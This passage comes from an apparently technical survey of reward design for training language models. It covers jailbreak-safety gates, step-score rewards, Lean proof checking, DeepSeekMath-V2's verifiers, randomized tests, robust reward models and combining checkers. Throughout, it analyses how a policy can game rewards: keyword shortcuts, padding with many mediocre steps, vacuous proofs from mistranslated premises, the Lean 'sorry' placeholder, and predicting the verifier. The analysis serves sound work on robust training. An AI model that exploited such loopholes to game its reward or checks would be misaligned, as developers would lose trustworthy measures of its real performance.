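| Unreadable | 0 | 0 |

Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same data with the gate instead of a weighted sum of the same components reduced the jailbreak success rate from 24.0% to 11.6% and refusals of harmless requests from 11.0% to 2.0%. A policy trained on the answer alone refused 15.6% of harmless requests. Leaks fell from 1.0% with the sum to 0.36% with the gate, but that is a difference of about two leaks on 300 test prompts.

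In the table, an unsafe answer after a wrong plan earns more than a safe one (0 versus −0.5). Jampani and colleagues add further terms that reward safe and useful answers, but the safe answer earns more overall only if those terms are worth more than 0.5.

A plan can also be correct by luck. Suppose a policy can tell that a request is harmful but guesses between the two harmful labels. If it refuses, it earns +2 half the time and −0.5 the other half, for an average of +0.75. A policy that labels every prompt containing "exploit" as a jailbreak would earn even more, as long as the keyword coincides with the category in training. The gate ties the answer to the plan, but a shortcut that produces both still earns the reward. The method also needs a correct plan for every training prompt, which is easy to provide with three categories but much harder for a proof or a long program.

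In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report that when a policy was trained directly on combined step scores, the scores rose while the proportion of right answers stayed flat. They therefore take the reward from the answer checker and use the step scores only if every rollout in a group fails. Such groups are common. Even after one pass through the training problems, a 7B model failed every attempt on 39% of the prompts in one mathematics collection and 78% in a harder one.

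In those groups, each step's total is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so an early step gets credit for what it leads to. The algorithm then compares each total with the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues report that accuracy across six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model.

Raising or rescaling all of a group's totals together provably leaves the advantages unchanged, so inflating every rollout equally brings no benefit. But extra steps don't affect every rollout equally. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, a solution with ten mediocre steps at 0.5 starts with a total of 5, while one with five good steps at 0.8 starts with 4. Unless something else in the training counters this, the longer, weaker solution gets the higher advantage.

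VeriGate does not remove flawed positives, and was not designed to. It does not use the step scores when a group contains both right and wrong answers, so an answer that is right by luck gets the same advantage as in ordinary GRPO.

### Proofs that a program can check

A learned judge's errors matter less where a program can check the reasoning itself. Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, has a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a policy cannot use confident wording to get an invalid step accepted. The developer still has to close some simple loopholes. For example, Lean allows the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so the reward must reject any proof that contains it.

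*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train models on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules in ordinary language, and the model must decide whether a claim is true, false or impossible to determine. It writes a separate line of reasoning for each possibility. The first includes a formal proof of the claim, the second includes a formal proof of its negation, and Lean checks both proofs.

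Their reward adds separate terms together instead of requiring every check to pass. The whole response gets credit for a correct final answer and for following the format. Each line of reasoning also gets a local reward, based on whether its conclusion is right, whether its proof passes and whether it agrees with the other lines. This local reward affects only the text of that line. An invalid proof of the claim can therefore lose credit even when the final answer is right, but the response as a whole still earns its reward. Average gains over the strongest comparison methods on six benchmarks were 1.8% for Qwen3-8B, 6.4% for Qwen3-4B and 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

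The third line of reasoning has no formal proof. Showing that a claim is undetermined means showing that neither it nor its negation follows from the facts, which Chen and colleagues do not require. A policy that answers "impossible to determine" whenever it fails to find a proof will often be right, and checking proofs will not distinguish it from a policy that has worked out why the facts are insufficient.

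The larger gap is between the puzzle and its formal version. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the puzzle's author meant. Suppose a puzzle says that all birds except penguins can fly, that penguins cannot fly, and that Tux is a penguin and therefore a bird. If the translation drops the exception, the premises imply that Tux both can and cannot fly. Every claim follows from contradictory premises, so Lean will accept a proof that Tux is a fish, or a proof of any other claim.

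A developer can catch this error by asking for proofs of both a claim and its negation, since both succeed only if the premises conflict. This test does not catch mistranslations that leave the premises consistent. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses them to state that one quantity is never smaller than another by writing that their difference is at least 0, the statement is true of any two numbers. The proof is then valid but trivial. If the policy also writes the formal statements, training will favour the ones that are easy to prove, so the translations need a separate check.

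### Proofs that a model checks

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, and translating it into Lean takes a lot of work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a language model to check written proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier read a proof, listed its problems and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

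This reward could also match by accident, because a verifier that rightly scored a bad proof 0 earned full reward even if the problems it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which rates whether the listed problems are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a right score backed by invented problems now earns little. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings may overstate the improvement because they came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward.

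The policy that writes proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. The table shows its maximum reward in several cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score for it | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot prove a theorem earns more reward by admitting it, and one that finds a gap in its proof earns even more by filling it. Without this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them.

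However, the honesty score depends on whether the policy agrees with the verifier, not on whether its assessment is true. If the verifier misses a flaw and the policy calls the proof perfect, the reward is 1.00. Friedl and colleagues analysed this situation, in which a sufficiently capable policy learns to predict the evaluator. Shao and colleagues respond by improving the verifier along with the policy. They collect many reports on each new proof, use the meta-verifier to confirm or reject the problems found, and turn the confirmed results into new training labels. Humans labelled nothing in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

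For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians who marked the results judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Their marks are better evidence than the verifier's because the policy had not been trained to match them on these proofs. They also show that the verifier's blind spots did not ruin training on this kind of problem.

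### Tests and tasks that change

A checker can test the result on more cases instead of examining the steps. A program that gives wrong output for 5% of inputs passes ten random tests about 60% of the time, but it passes 60 random tests only about 5% of the time. If the checker draws new inputs for each rollout, the policy also can't learn the expected results of a fixed test suite.

More tests help only if their inputs include cases where a faulty program fails. The faulty seaborn patch described earlier failed when one column had missing values and the other did not. A generator that always removed whole rows would never produce such a case, however many tests it generated. Each new input also needs a correct result to compare with, and taking that result from the developers' own program brings back the problem of overly strict tests.

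Changing the task works in a similar way. A program can generate new medal tables and work out which nation won the most silver in each. The reward can then require the same method to succeed on several tables. The effect is large in the invented example from the section on training updates. The table below keeps that example's success rates and initial shares of rollouts (20%, 30% and 50%). It assumes that the policy uses one method on all five versions of a task and that the results are independent.

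| Method | Success on one task | Advantage | Success on all five | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 90% | +0.97 | 59% | +1.29 |
| Shortcut | 60% | +0.36 | 8% | −0.18 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 12% | −0.61 | about 0% | −0.41 |

With one task, training strengthens the shortcut at first. With five, it weakens the shortcut from the start.

Besides requiring extra computation, the strict reward lowers the average success rate from 42% to 14%, which raises the chance that a group of eight contains no success from about 1% to about 30%. It therefore suits a policy that already solves a fair share of the tasks. Early in training, averaging over the five versions would give more groups something to learn from, but it would also leave the shortcut with a positive advantage.

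Randomization removes some coincidences and leaves others in place, as does renaming the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles. If the generator of medal tables always gave the gold leader the most silver as well, five tables would be no better than one for distinguishing answers based on gold from answers based on silver.

### Comparisons that separate quality from style

The training data for a reward model should also include answers that differ in length or tone but are equally good, and answers in the same style that differ in quality.

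Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a first step in *RRM* by creating new training comparisons in which answers are moved between prompts. If a prompt asks for a soup recipe, a short recipe should beat a long, polished explanation of tax law, even if people preferred that explanation under its own prompt. If neither answer belongs to the prompt, the pair counts as a tie. Length and formatting therefore do not predict the winner in the new pairs. The method needs no list of features to remove and no new human labels, but it enlarged the training data from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

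Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gains came from difficult conversations (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers of 1,723 characters on average instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

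Liu and colleagues also deliberately created a spurious correlation by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. When they later added the phrase to randomly chosen candidates, the standard reward model picked candidates with the phrase more often than the new one did.

They claim that their extra swapped pairs completely remove the influence of such features. That seems too strong, because the swapped pairs only teach the reward model to prefer relevant answers, and a relevant answer can be wrong. Consider a reward model that ranks relevant answers above irrelevant ones, treats two irrelevant answers as equal, and prefers the longer of two relevant answers. It would judge every swapped pair correctly, but if a policy's answers were all relevant, it would still rank them by length.

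*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method in which a language model names the qualities that a good answer to a question needs, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and is told to change as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version as the winner. It combines these pairs with ties much like RRM's, made by placing pairs of answers under an unrelated question.

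The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of three reward models that Srivastava and colleagues built from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The average includes a fourth category, easy conversations, on which all three scored above 97%.

| Reward model | Difficult conversations | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
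| Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

RRM lost accuracy on safety here and gained on reasoning. Liu and colleagues had found the reverse with other training data, so RRM's effect on a single category is hard to predict. Crome's lead over RRM was widest on safety and reasoning, where an answer can be relevant and well presented but wrong. Leaving out the tied pairs made Crome worse, which suggests that a reward model needs both kinds of pair.

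Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged, such as paraphrases and irrelevant insertions. Its accuracy on reworded comparisons was still about a fifth lower than on the originals.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so length still predicts which answer is preferred. They tried paraphrasing answers to vary only the style, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label false. A rewrite may also carry traces of the model that wrote it. If most rewrites in the data were worse than the originals, the reward model could learn to penalize the rewriting model's style. The method also depends on the language model to identify what makes an answer good, so if it omits a quality that people care about, no pair will teach the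 reward model to recognize that quality.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how well each answer reflects what its prompt asked, instead of adding new pairs. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and a smaller error indicates a better match. The reward model then learns more from pairs in which the preferred answer also fits the prompt better. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

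On its own, the decoder scored original answers above versions with added stylistic padding in 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance at picking the answers people preferred, because it measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and both answers usually fit. It can also give good answers low scores, since a refusal of a harmful request looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues had to switch the adjustment off for pairs in which the preferred answer fit much worse than the rejected one. An answer that just repeated the question would presumably fit very well.

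### Combining checkers

These designs fail in different ways, so a developer may want to require an output to pass two of them. Suppose two checkers each pass 10% of wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong outputs pass both. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation between the errors | Wrong outputs that pass both |
|---|---|
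| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Independence is a strong assumption. Two judges from the same family of models probably miss many of the same errors, and two test suites may omit the same edge case. Running one judge repeatedly has the same limit. If a model detects a certain flaw in 5% of readings, 64 independent readings will catch it 96% of the time, but if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the flaw, 64 readings will catch it no more often than one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a single model wrote the proofs and carried out all 64 checks, so passing them all was much weaker evidence than passing 64 independent checks would have been.

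A developer can estimate how much two checkers' errors overlap by running both on outputs already known to be wrong. If each checker passes 100 out of 1,000, about 10 would pass both if the checkers' errors were independent. If 55 pass both, the correlation is about 0.5, and the second checker catches only 45 of the 100 wrong outputs that the first one passes.

The estimate describes outputs from before training. Under the combined reward, only wrong outputs that pass both checkers still earn anything, so training will favour whatever those outputs have in common. If the original 1% all came from one repeatable trick, a policy that learns it will earn full reward every time. Fewer tricks should fool both checkers if they work on different principles, such as a test suite and a reading of the code.

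Requiring outputs to pass both checkers also rejects more sound work. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs and the errors are independent, 19% fail at least one of them. If too many sound outputs are rejected, a developer may do better to leave the second checker out of the reward and run it only on a sample of outputs. The second checker then no longer prevents rewards for outputs that pass the first by luck, but the policy isn't trained to fool it, so a growing gap between the two pass rates is a sign that the policy has begun to exploit the first.
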